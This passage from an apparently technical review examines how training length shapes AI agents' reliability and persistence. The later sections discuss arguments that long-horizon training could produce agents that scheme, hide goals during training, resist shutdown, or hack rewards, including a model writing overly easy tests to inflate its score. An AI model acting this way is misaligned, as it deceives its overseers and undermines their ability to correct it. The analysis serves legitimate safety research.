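The effect may not be general. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), the same small model learned four-step tasks perfectly but solved only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Its individual decisions got worse, so compounding errors can't fully explain the drop. Even when given a correct history before every action, the model chose the right next action only 68.8% of the time in the eight-step tasks and 50.4% in the sixteen-step tasks. The experiment doesn't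 directly contradict Kim and colleagues, because its models learned by imitating correct examples instead of by reinforcement learning, and the longer tasks also gave them more to keep track of. But it is evidence against assuming that steps learned reliably in short tasks will stay reliable in long ones.

### Longer chains inside one response

*h1*, the study by Motwani and colleagues that links school mathematics problems, has no environment at all, and it runs into much the same trouble. The researchers describe the chance $s_j$ that everything is still correct after problem $j$ as

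$$s_j = p \, \sigma_j \, s_{j-1}, \qquad s_0 = 1$$

Here $p$ is the accuracy on a single problem and $\sigma_j$ is the reliability of carrying the earlier results forward. If errors were independent, every $\sigma_j$ would be 1. If we set only $\sigma_1$ to 1, the accuracies in the paper imply that $\sigma_2$ to $\sigma_5$ are roughly 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64. These are all well below 1, but they don't fall steadily.

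Before training, the model solved 3.57% of chains of five problems. If all chains were equally hard, 56% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success. Motwani and colleagues found that training only on chains of five brought no improvement on long chains, and neither did mixing all lengths from the start with the same amount of computation. The model did improve with a curriculum of 200 training steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on. After training on chains of up to four, it solved 9.23% of chains of five without having practised any, which would cut the share of groups with no success to 21%.

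The whole curriculum raised accuracy to 9.82% on chains of five and from 6.70% to 18.77% on chains of four. These are large relative gains, but the model still failed about nine times out of ten when given five school problems in a row. Training only on single problems raised accuracy on chains of two from 35.06% to 39.42%, whereas it reached 56.22% after training on chains of two. So the model seems to have learned something about carrying results forward that it could not learn from practising the steps separately.

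R-HORIZON used harder problems and models that already wrote long traces. DeepSeek-R1, the full reasoning model that followed R1-Zero, solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition, but only 24.6% of chains of five problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. Models often stopped early and answered only some of the questions, so not every failure came from losing an intermediate result.

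R-HORIZON's training experiment started with a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. This model initially solved 11.8% of chains of eight problems from a standard mathematics test. More reinforcement learning on single problems lowered that to 8.4%, while training on chains of four raised it to 50.6%. Training on chains also helped with single questions from the 2024 competition, where the model scored 65.4% after training on pairs and 57.9% after training on single questions.

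In most of these runs, the model received a reward if the last answer in the chain was right. Others used a stricter rule that rewarded the model only if every answer was right. For models trained on pairs, the stricter rule raised average accuracy on chained problems from 36.5% to 40.2% and left accuracy on single problems about the same. Both rules give one score for the whole response, so what the score depends on can matter even without rewards for individual steps.

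These results and Kim and colleagues' study show that sparse rewards make long tasks hard to learn, whether or not the model interacts with an environment. They don't show that training with an environment and training without one produce the same abilities. In R-HORIZON's web-search tasks, for instance, many trained reasoning models could no longer call tools.

### Who decides how long an attempt lasts

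R1-Zero is the standard example of a model learning to reason at greater length. Its responses grew longer during training, and GRPO can produce this growth without any reward for length. If attempts that check a result or try a second method are right more often, they get more of the positive advantages, and the update makes both behaviors more likely. Response length also jumped when DeepSeek-AI raised the cap, so the growth depended partly on a limit the trainers set.

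Reinforcement learning doesn't always make responses longer. If short attempts are right just as often as long ones, writing more brings no advantage. R-HORIZON reports that training on chained problems led the model to use its response length more efficiently and to divide it better among the problems.

An agent also learns how many turns to take, but it has less control over that number than over the length of its reasoning. It can always add another paragraph of reasoning, but it can take another useful turn only if the task is unfinished and the environment still responds. A purchase ends when the order goes through, and a lost game may end after ten moves. The trainers choose the tasks, build the environment and cap the number of turns. *GlyphBench* (2026), a collection of games for training language models, limits episodes in its 303 standard tasks to 512 steps to reduce the resources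 needed to collect each training example.

A rise in reasoning length during training partly reflects what the model learned, while a rise in interaction length may only mean that someone changed a setting. To tell the difference, a reader needs to know the cap on interaction length, the length of the tasks and the number of turns in successful attempts.

### Raising the cap

Setting a high cap on interaction turns from the start often makes training unstable. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agent training as highly unstable and prone to collapse, which limits how long the interactions can be. In a web-search task in *AgentGym-RL*, an agent with a cap of 10 turns explored more but often fell into repetition, and training collapsed. A cap of 5 turns kept training stable but limited the agent's performance.

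*AgentGym-RL* addresses this by starting with a low cap and raising it in stages, $h_{t+1} = h_t + \delta_h$, where $h_t$ is the maximum number of turns in stage $t$. In the web-search task, the staged run ended with higher rewards than the runs with either fixed cap. The curriculum in *h1* is similar, but Motwani and colleagues lengthened the problems themselves, so a model in the first stage could finish every problem it saw. An agent under a low cap may face tasks that need more turns than it has, and it can learn only from the tasks it can finish within the cap.

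*Elastic Horizon*, by Zhang and colleagues, starts from the objection that such schedules only go up. The method keeps a record of how many turns recent successful attempts took and finds the 90th percentile, $P_{90}$, the length within which nine out of ten of them finished. It adds some headroom $\Delta$ and moves the cap $K$ part of the way there:

$$K_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)K_t + \alpha(P_{90} + \Delta)$$

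Suppose the cap is 40, nine out of ten successes finish within 18 turns, $\Delta$ is 4, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is then 22, and the next cap is 38.2. If the agent later begins to solve tasks that take 30 turns, the target rises.

Zhang and colleagues first trained agents under a range of fixed caps and found that success rates levelled off above a certain cap. Their method then settled in that flat region whether it started from a cap of 10 or of 50. It had the best success rates of the schedules they compared, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step. A weakness is that the record can't contain a success longer than the current cap, because an attempt that reaches the cap unfinished scores zero. If a task needs 60 turns and the agent has never had more than 25, the record can't show that a higher cap would help. The method can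 detect longer successes only within the headroom, a few turns at a time.

*Explore More, Drift Less*, by contrast, argues against shortening episodes. It says that low caps on episode length, small groups and the removal of hard tasks deprive the agent of complete attempts in which it makes an error and recovers, and that researchers then mistake the result for a limit of training on outcomes. Its method keeps the hard tasks, uses larger groups and penalises drift. A 14B model trained this way gained more than 50 percentage points on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, and reached 86.9% on the normal test set. This is good evidence that a single final score can be enough to train an agent for long interactions. It is weaker evidence against curricula, because the method changed several things at once and allowed the trained agent more turns at test time.

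Some tasks are too slow for any of these methods to run in full. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers by writing and running the code, which can take more than 12 hours per attempt. The training limited each attempt by elapsed time instead of turns and extended the limit in stages. When time ran out, a judge model scored the code against a list of requirements. Unfinished work could therefore earn partial credit, which makes it less likely that every attempt in a group gets the same score.

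The agent's long runs came more from imitation than from reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning began, Liu and colleagues trained the model to imitate recorded attempts by a stronger one, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, cutting the recordings into overlapping pieces that fitted into the model's context. This raised the average number of turns from 114.9 to 732.7 and the score on paper reproduction from 38.63 to 55.92. Reinforcement learning with growing time limits added another 6.67 points to the score. The harness also contributed to the length of the runs by blocking the tool for ending the task during the early part of an attempt.

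A time limit also keeps later consequences from affecting the reward. Liu and colleagues give the example of a two-hour limit. Under that limit, an experiment that needs three hours can't return its result before scoring. The agent may still earn credit for the code that launched the experiment, but this reward can't depend on the result.

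## Can longer thinking take the place of more interaction?

Thinking can't reveal hidden facts, as the eight-file example shows, but most tasks also contain things the agent could work out, so it isn't clear how to divide a limited number of tokens between thinking and acting. *Thinking vs. Doing* compares the two directly and finds a small advantage for acting.

### The same tokens, spent differently

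The researchers used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, as the agent on 62 tasks from WebArena, a collection of self-hosted websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. They used WebArena's own checks to determine whether each task had succeeded. The agent could take up to 30 steps on each task, far more than most need.

The agent succeeded 14.76% of the time when it wrote only an action at each step, and 23.81% of the time when it wrote a reasoning trace before each action. The researchers took the second setup as their baseline and tried several ways of using more tokens. To add interaction, they waited until the agent said it had finished, then told it to check the page, think again and continue if necessary. To add thinking, they inserted phrases such as "Wait, let me think deeper" between the agent's reasoning and its action, one to four times per step. They also sampled three, five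 or seven candidate actions at each step and took the most common one.

Repeated re-checking raised success to at least 28%. Forced thinking levelled off at about 26%, and voting used the most tokens for the least improvement. The agent changed its action about 25% of the time after a re-check and 15% of the time after a forced wait, when it mostly just reordered its subtasks. The differences were smaller when the researchers applied each method only once:

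| Method, applied once | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 23.81% |
| Forced wait | 24.81% |
| Vote among actions | 25.03% |
| Re-check | 26.14% |
| Re-check and forced wait | 26.33% |
| Re-check and vote | 27.36% |

With 62 tasks, each task accounts for 1.6 percentage points. The gap between one re-check and one forced wait is therefore less than one task, and the gap between the two methods' best results is a little more than one. Averaging over three runs helps, but all three used the same tasks.

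The re-check also gives the agent a chance both to think and to act. In one example, the agent had stopped on a page that displayed the right address. After the prompt, it noticed that the task was to change the address and clicked the button to do so. It could see its mistake by rereading the instructions, without any new information, but it needed another action to fix it. A cleaner experiment would also include a version in which the agent thinks again at the end but can't act.

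A re-check also comes when the agent is about to commit to an answer, while forced waits come at every step, including easy ones. Most runs capped each response at 1,024 tokens, and Gemma 3 isn't a reasoning model, so this was a weak test of long thinking.

Letting the agent think before each action produced the largest gain in the whole experiment, about nine points. More thinking hardly helped this model. A more elaborate prompt, which asked it to summarise, plan and verify, scored 23.33%, slightly below the simple prompt.

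### Training an agent to use more steps

The researchers then trained agents with a simple form of reinforcement learning called filtered behaviour cloning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and learns to imitate only its successful attempts. With a limit of 5 steps during training, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped too early even when the test allowed more steps. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly, at first treating moves such as going back or trying random links as if they had caused its successes.

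Their method, Test-Time Interaction (TTI), raises the limit during training. In round $i$ the limit is

$$h_i = \min(h_{\min} \cdot i,\ h_{\max})$$

With $h_{\min}$ at 10 and $h_{\max}$ at 30, the step limit is 10 in the first round, 20 in the second, and 30 from the third onward. This schedule scored 32.25% on the 62 test tasks, against 29.50% for one that added one step per round. The slower schedule had reached a limit of 19 after ten rounds, so the comparison partly reflects how many steps the agents had practised with.

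For the main experiments, the researchers generated 128,000 practice tasks for WebVoyager, a benchmark of real websites, and 11,000 for WebArena. A larger Gemma model judged which attempts had succeeded, and its verdicts matched WebArena's own checks 88.9% of the time.

| Agent | WebVoyager | WebArena, all 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B before training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Trained with a limit of 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
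| Trained with a limit of 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Trained with TTI | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The agent trained with a fixed 30-step limit took many more steps than the untrained model and did worse on WebVoyager. More interaction therefore isn't useful unless the agent learns what to do with it. Under TTI, the number of steps first fell and then rose as the limit went up, along with the number of times the agent went back or started a new search. For example, when one recipe page had a pop-up the agent couldn't close and another gave no baking temperature, it returned to the list and found a third recipe that met every condition.

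As the attempts grew longer, the reasoning at each step got shorter. By the end, the TTI agent wrote much shorter traces than the one trained with a limit of 10. The researchers suggest that it had learned to trade thinking for interaction. *ASTER* (2026) reports something similar in models that began training on examples with many tool calls. Their responses quickly became shorter early in reinforcement learning.

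This doesn't show that the shorter thinking helped, because TTI had no comparison run that kept the traces long while the number of steps grew. One failure suggests it may have hurt. Asked for a software repository from 2022, the agent found one from 2021, wrote that it didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. The researchers say that more deliberate reasoning at each step might prevent such errors. TTI also did badly on some sites, such as GitHub, where it scored 45.2%, below the untrained model's 54.8%, partly because it searched elsewhere instead of using the site's own filters.

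There is decent evidence that a small model can learn to browse better by practising with a gradually rising step limit. The evidence that acting beats thinking for the same number of tokens is weaker. It comes from one kind of task, in which much of what the agent needs is on pages it hasn't opened.

### When a longer trace does the work of many turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* has the strongest evidence in favor of longer thinking, from a task in which the model has almost nothing to discover. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of many five-letter words. It then receives words from the dictionary, looks up their numbers, and keeps a running total. The researchers supply both the knowledge and the plan, so the task tests only execution.

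On this task, Qwen3-32B, answering without a reasoning trace, got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns more than half its runs contained a mistake. The researchers also measured how many words a model could handle in a single response while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, managed no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed over 100. Among the leading reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

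Here a long reasoning trace replaces many turns, much as an agent could fill in a whole Sudoku grid in one response. Each new turn provides only the next words of the plan, which the researchers can supply all at once.

Thinking also kept models' earlier mistakes from leading to new ones. The researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers was wrong, then checked whether it updated the total correctly at turn 100. They scored only the update, so starting from a wrong total didn't count against the model. Models without reasoning traces, including larger ones, made more errors as the share of wrong answers rose. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about equally accurate whatever the share, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

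The researchers offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue the pattern in front of them. Alternatively, the models may have ignored earlier turns, since the set-up removed their old traces and the new ones didn't refer to earlier answers. The second explanation has some support, because models without traces also improved when they could see only the last few turns. Ignoring earlier turns works for a running total, but it is riskier in software repair, where an agent that forgets a failed fix may try it again.

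The same weakness may affect real agents. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them looked like this kind of spiral, though they note that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective. If that is roughly right, thinking can make long interactions more reliable even when it can't shorten them.

### Puzzles with and without tools

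A 2025 argument about puzzles centred on the same difference between working out a plan and carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution with $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so its length is easy to control by changing the number of discs.

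On easy versions of the puzzles, models without long reasoning traces did as well as reasoning models or better, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds of model scored zero on the hardest versions. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote shorter traces, even though they were well under their length limit. Giving the models the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted these results as a limit on reasoning, but they also fit the finding that models can fail at executing a procedure they already have.

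Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out every move. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models were marked as failing them. In the Tower of Hanoi, at ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to write out the solution for only 12 or 13 discs. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing all 32,767 moves would take about 328,000.

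The first objection is correct, but the token limit doesn't explain why models began to fail at around eight discs, where the 255-move solution would take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models ended their answers early rather than running out of tokens. He also says that he ran too few trials for a firm statistical result. The program is still a single response with no observation in it, so its success shows that an answer in a better form can replace a very long one, but not that interaction helps.

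The argument about interaction comes from *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), which attributes the failures to a lack of tools. The paper tested OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, on river-crossing puzzles. Using text alone, o4-mini failed with five pairs of travellers and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved a version with 20 pairs. Its first method was wrong, but it tested the method in a simulation and, when that failed, switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, had the same tool and solved the versions with up to five pairs. On the 20-pair version, it ran a faulty method and submitted the invalid result.

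These few recorded sessions, with two models that differ in many ways, can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that a tool alone wasn't enough. The interpreter gave o4-mini a reliable check on its own plan but, as in the polygon example, revealed no hidden facts. The model then had to recognise the failure and think of something else.

### Agents that think instead of looking

A model that reasons well may also rely too much on its reasoning. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix real software bugs. Some agents kept planning without acting on the plan. Others issued a chain of commands without waiting for the first result, or gave up because they predicted a fix wouldn't work.

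A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for this kind of "overthinking". Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and the others 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs. This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since an agent that is stuck has less to act on and may plan more. The scoring model had access to the errors along the way but not to whether the final fix had worked.

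This is not evidence against long thinking. When Cuadron and colleagues set OpenAI's o1 to high reasoning effort, it fixed 29.1% of the bugs, compared with 21.0% at low effort, and its overthinking score was slightly lower. Letting the high-effort version use its built-in format for tool calls made a larger difference, raising the share of bugs fixed to 47.7% and more than halving the overthinking score. The score in effect measures how much an agent acts on guesses it could have checked, which it can do after a long trace or a short one.

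More recent results on thinking modes are mixed. *AgentGym2* (2026) found that thinking versions of models interacted less than the ordinary versions. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B interacted least of all the models tested and scored 5.31 points lower than the ordinary version. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), thinking improved web search and question answering for two smaller Qwen3 models, but it used more tokens. It also reduced the number of malformed requests. Thinking seems to help when the agent uses it to choose and write better actions, and to hurt when it replaces actions the agent needed to take.

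### Longer interactions with stronger models

Newer agents do benefit from more turns on suitable tasks. The web-searching agent in *IterResearch* correctly answered 5.5% of 200 difficult questions with a limit of 2 turns and 50.1% with a limit of 2,048. Most of the improvement came between 16 and 128 turns. In *SWE-Master* (2026), two software agents improved substantially when the limit rose from 25 to 150 turns, while the amount of text they could read at once stayed fixed.

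Those experiments are fairly convincing because they change the turn limit and keep the model the same. But they don't test whether using the same tokens for longer thinking would help as much, so they support only half of the claim in *Thinking vs. Doing*. *MiroThinker* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made a research agent interact for longer and raised its accuracy by 8 to 10 points on average. The training could also have improved the agent in other ways, so longer interaction may not explain the whole gain.

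Models that interact more can score lower than models that interact less. *SceneActBench* (2026) tested 11 configurations on tasks with three-dimensional scenes and found a rank correlation of −0.68 between interaction and performance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 had almost the same score, though Claude made 39.1 tool calls per run and GPT made 19.9. A stronger model may need fewer attempts, so the correlation doesn't show how taking more steps would affect a single model's score.

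The benefit of a long run also fades. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared continuing one run with restarting the task several times and keeping the best attempt, and rated the results with Elo, the chess rating system. Restarting gains the same number of Elo points each time the computation doubles. Once the harness had compressed the agents' history a few times to make room, extra turns raised the rating only about as much as extra attempts, which suggests that the agents weren't learning much from what they had already seen.

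### Choosing between them

Longer reasoning can replace turns whose results the agent can predict, though running a program or a test may be more reliable as the chance of a mistake grows. Interaction can also replace thinking when trying something takes little effort, can be undone and has a clear result.

After an interaction, the agent still has to interpret the answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* varied how a fixed amount of work was split between the number of turns and the steps in each turn, and no split was best for all models. Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very many or very few turns.

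Tool speed also matters. *Timely Machine* (2026) argues that slow tools favour more careful thinking before each call, while fast tools may favour shorter thinking and more calls. Suppose an agent has ten minutes and thinks for 20 seconds per turn. If each call takes one second, cutting the thinking to 5 seconds per turn raises the number of complete turns from 28 to 100. If each call takes a minute, the same cut raises it only from 7 to 9.

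*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) proposes sampling several possible actions and spending extra computation only when they disagree. This seems sensible, but disagreement doesn't show whether the agent needs to think longer or gather more information. For example, if the samples split evenly among eight unopened files, the agent should open one rather than think longer.

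## What is persistent goal pursuit, and why might training length produce it?

The experiments on thinking and acting measured whether agents finished their tasks. They don't show whether training also makes an agent keep pursuing a goal. People mean at least three different things when they call an agent persistent.

### Three kinds of persistence

Task persistence means continuing to work on a given task after errors and setbacks. Researchers could test for it by blocking the usual route, for instance by making a download link fail, and seeing whether the agent finds another way to complete the task. A long run alone doesn't show task persistence. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" kept going for 81 more turns, but only to report that it was waiting.

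Goal stability means keeping the same goal over a long run despite distraction or pressure. A volunteer who agrees to sort a library's donated books by subject has a stable goal if they are still sorting by subject after five hours, two phone calls and a passer-by's suggestion to sort by colour. Researchers could test an agent by inserting a distraction, or a request from someone with no authority over the task, and checking which goal its later actions serve. If the user changes the instructions, the agent should change its goal, so that change doesn't count as instability.

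Chen and colleagues describe agents that declare a half-finished job done, a failure of task persistence, and agents that quietly drift from their goal, a failure of goal stability. An agent can have either problem without the other. For example, it might overcome every obstacle while pursuing the wrong goal.

The third kind of persistence is pursuing an outcome beyond the task the user set. A gardener agrees to clear weeds for one afternoon, then comes back unasked the next week to clear more. An agent would show this by working toward the outcome after the task had ended, or by doing worse on the task to get more of the outcome later. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes one way this could arise, in which a model learns to plan toward internally represented goals that then generalise to a broad scope.

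Users generally want the first two kinds, within reason. The third is the main worry, because an agent with a goal of its own might resist when people try to stop it. It is also the hardest to rule out. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, suggests offering a model a choice between gold coins now and more gold coins after the episode. Taking the later coins would be evidence of a goal that extends beyond the episode, but declining them would be ambiguous, because a model that understands it is in training might decline them to hide its goal.

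### From obstacles to wanting

The best-known argument that long tasks produce persistent agents comes from Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A long task in the real world involves surprises that the agent can't foresee.
2. To succeed anyway, the agent has to notice each obstacle, get around it and steer back toward the same target. If each obstacle sent it toward a new target, it would rarely reach the original one.
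3. An agent that brings about the same outcome from many starting points, past many obstacles, "wants" that outcome in the behaviourist sense. This describes its behaviour and makes no claim about feelings.
4. AI systems that become good at long tasks will therefore show more wanting.
5. What they want need not be what their trainers rewarded. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things like good meals and friends, and later invented birth control.
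6. If people then try to shut such a system down, they are one more obstacle for it to get around.

Soares considers the link between long tasks and wanting almost a tautology, and says he gives even less argument for the fifth step.

The first two steps explain why interaction might matter more than long reasoning. An agent usually can't write its whole plan in advance, because it would need a branch for every result it might get. With 40 turns and three possible results per turn, the full plan would have $3^{40}$ branches, or about 12 quintillion. An agent that waits for each result only has to plan for the branch that actually occurs.

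But the argument depends more on obstacles than on the number of turns. An agent could copy addresses into a spreadsheet for 200 turns without having to change its plan. Soares's examples of long tasks also mix the two kinds of length. They include large engineering projects, which are full of surprises, and a long series of novels with foreshadowing, which a model could in principle write without receiving any observations.

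The move from the fourth step to the sixth is harder to accept. A satnav recalculates the route after every wrong turn and blocked road, so by Soares's definition it wants, to some small degree, to reach the address. But it stops guiding once the driver arrives, and the driver can enter a different address at any time. For an agent to resist a shutdown, its target would have to outlast the task or take priority over the user's wishes. Steering around obstacles within a task doesn't show that the target does either. Training might even have the opposite effect, because an agent that practises on thousands of different repairs has to take its target from each new prompt and drop the old one.

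One critic, commenting under the post, objected that agents built on language models already steer around obstacles toward whatever the prompt asks for, and that changing the prompt changes their target. The critic added that arguments about danger need more than this, because they depend on people being unable to control or test what the system wants. A defender replied that the post claims only that the ability comes with wanting, and that whether people can see and control the wants is a separate question. On that reading, the first four steps survive the objection, but the sixth has little support.

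The same critic suggested a different cause. A system that earns high reward in a wide variety of contexts is likely to pursue reward, or something correlated with it, however long the tasks are. If that is right, many varied short tasks could matter as much as a few long ones.

A later review of Soares's post lists three ways to avoid the bad outcome. An agent might also want to act with integrity, and want this more than it wants to finish the task. It might want things in a way that doesn't carry over to new situations, such as a chance to escape control. Or people might not build AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The first two depend on what else the agent learns in training, which the number of turns doesn't determine.

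Hubinger (2025) makes a stronger and more specific claim in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He recalls telling an audience in early 2024 that enough outcome-based reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long horizons "will select for misaligned agents". He put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20–25%, the highest of the three risks he listed. Both the claim and the estimate are his own judgements rather than measurements. The claim requires an outcome reward, influence on the world and a long horizon, so it wouldn't apply to every task with many turns. One critic accepted that such training would make agents more like optimisers, but doubted that the effect would be large enough to matter.

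### Planning inside a single response

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an online essay published about three months after OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1, argues that reinforcement learning on hard problems is already a concern, even if the model takes no actions in the world. It says that training a model only to imitate human text gives it no incentive to plan ahead, because the objective is just to produce a good next token. An outcome reward directly rewards planning, because an early token is useful if it leads to a right answer much later. The essay predicts that strategic and agentic behaviour will follow.

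The contrast with imitation is slightly overstated because, as Carlsmith notes, learning to predict text also rewards computation that helps with later tokens, due to how language models work internally. But an outcome reward affects computation over a much longer span, covering all 30,000 tokens of the invented proof.

A long proof also has obstacles. When an intermediate claim turns out to be false, the model has to find another route to the same theorem. That is close to the second step of Soares's argument, with no environment involved. It seems plausible that training on long proofs would produce task persistence, and some goal stability as well, since a model that loses track of the theorem won't prove it. But the obstacles are narrower, because they come only from the problem and the model's own mistakes. No one interrupts the model or changes the situation halfway through.

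The argument for the third kind of persistence relies on the model's existing knowledge. The model was trained on a great deal of text about businesses, governments and computers, so it can reason about consequences that never came up in its training on mathematics. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people can turn a capable reasoner into an agent just by giving it tools and a prompt to keep pursuing some goal. But the goal then comes from the prompt, like the satnav's address. Practice at planning has made the model better at reaching that goal but has not given it a new one.

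A goal could still extend beyond the task in another way. Carlsmith considers a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. It might learn the goal "solve the problem I've been given", which has no time limit, so it might still favour a solution after the five minutes are up. In an isolated exercise, the model can't help solve the problem later, so the missing time limit rarely lowers its score and training does little to correct it. But training doesn't directly encourage a goal without a time limit either. If the model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem sometime this century, it would receive no reward, and the update would make such letters less likely.

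*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* also agrees that training a model to accomplish things in the real world is far more dangerous than training it on difficult mathematics, and that training on mathematics is more dangerous than plain language modelling. Another objection in the discussion was that reasoning models learn to answer questions correctly, not to change the world. This is a strong objection to the claim that long reasoning produces goals beyond the task, but a weaker one to the claim that it produces task persistence. Hubinger's later warning doesn't help the essay much, because a proof doesn't involve influencing the world.

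### Which consequences affect the reward

A third view is that persistence depends on the rewarded span, the stretch of consequences that can raise or lower the reward. Suppose a model writes a one-page business plan in a single response, people carry it out for a year, and the trainers then score the model by the profit. The reasoning and the interaction are both short, but the rewarded span is a year. Conversely, an agent could act for 1,000 turns while the trainers score each turn separately, so no action gets credit for what happens later.

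Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is whatever unit people find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Nothing that happens after training ends can affect the updates, so if training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, though it may be much shorter.

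An episode can differ from the span of time over which training rewards the agent. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives receives 10 points a day, while one that always takes receives 1. If each day is an episode, simple policy-gradient methods, the family that GRPO belongs to, train the agent to take the point, because they compare the day's actions by that day's reward, and taking always adds 1. In this case, the episode and the rewarded span are both one day.

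Q-learning, another common method, can instead favor a policy that earns more over several days, even when the trainers set it to ignore future days. It keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. An agent that has been giving for a while tends to give on days when it also receives 10 points from giving the day before, so its estimate for giving is too high. In experiments that Carlsmith cites, some of these agents ended up giving almost 90% of the time.

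Selection between training runs can also lengthen the span. Suppose 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, and the trainers keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrifices early games to learn something useful for the last one has an advantage, even if every game has a separate reward. Carlsmith expects this kind of pressure to be weaker than the pressure from the updates.

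A model's goals may extend beyond the span that training rewards. Evolution could not have selected humans for effects a trillion years from now, yet some people care about them. Carlsmith gives several reasons why a model might be similar. A time limit may be an extra detail that training has to add to a goal. Models may also measure time in tokens, clicks or simulated steps, so a limit of 100 clicks learned in training might correspond to any length of time after release.

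However, training doesn't directly encourage the model to care about anything beyond the span, and it penalises such concern whenever it reduces reward within the span. Trainers can strengthen this effect by deliberately offering the model chances to give up reward within the span for gains beyond it, and penalising it for taking them. This works best before the model understands that it is in training.

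Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes, such as month-long ones, would make goals that extend beyond the episode at least somewhat more likely. He reasons that a model with more practice at thinking about distant consequences would have more of the habits and knowledge such goals require, though he calls part of this intuition very hazy. On his account, lengthening the rewarded span might make a goal with no time limit easier to learn, even though it doesn't directly reward one.

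### Many steps, each rewarded on its own

If an agent's behaviour depends on the rewarded span, shortening that span should change the behaviour even when the task keeps the same number of steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it, and a multi-step hack might include an early action that makes a later evaluation easier to fool.

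Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a$ that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards for the rest of the episode:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big] \Big)$$

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the sum over later steps and adds an approval score:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \big)$$

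Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. Training works like this:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how promising the action looks without seeing how it turns out.
3. The trainers add this approval to any immediate reward, and update the agent on that action using only the total.
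4. The agent continues to the next step, and nothing that happens there changes the reward for the earlier action.

The agent can still carry out a long plan, because the overseer can approve of steps that will help later. But the foresight that training rewards now comes from the overseer's judgement rather than from the results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

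In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from Google, first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Gemini could therefore cheat by writing correct tests that were too easy, for example by choosing inputs that all gave the same output.

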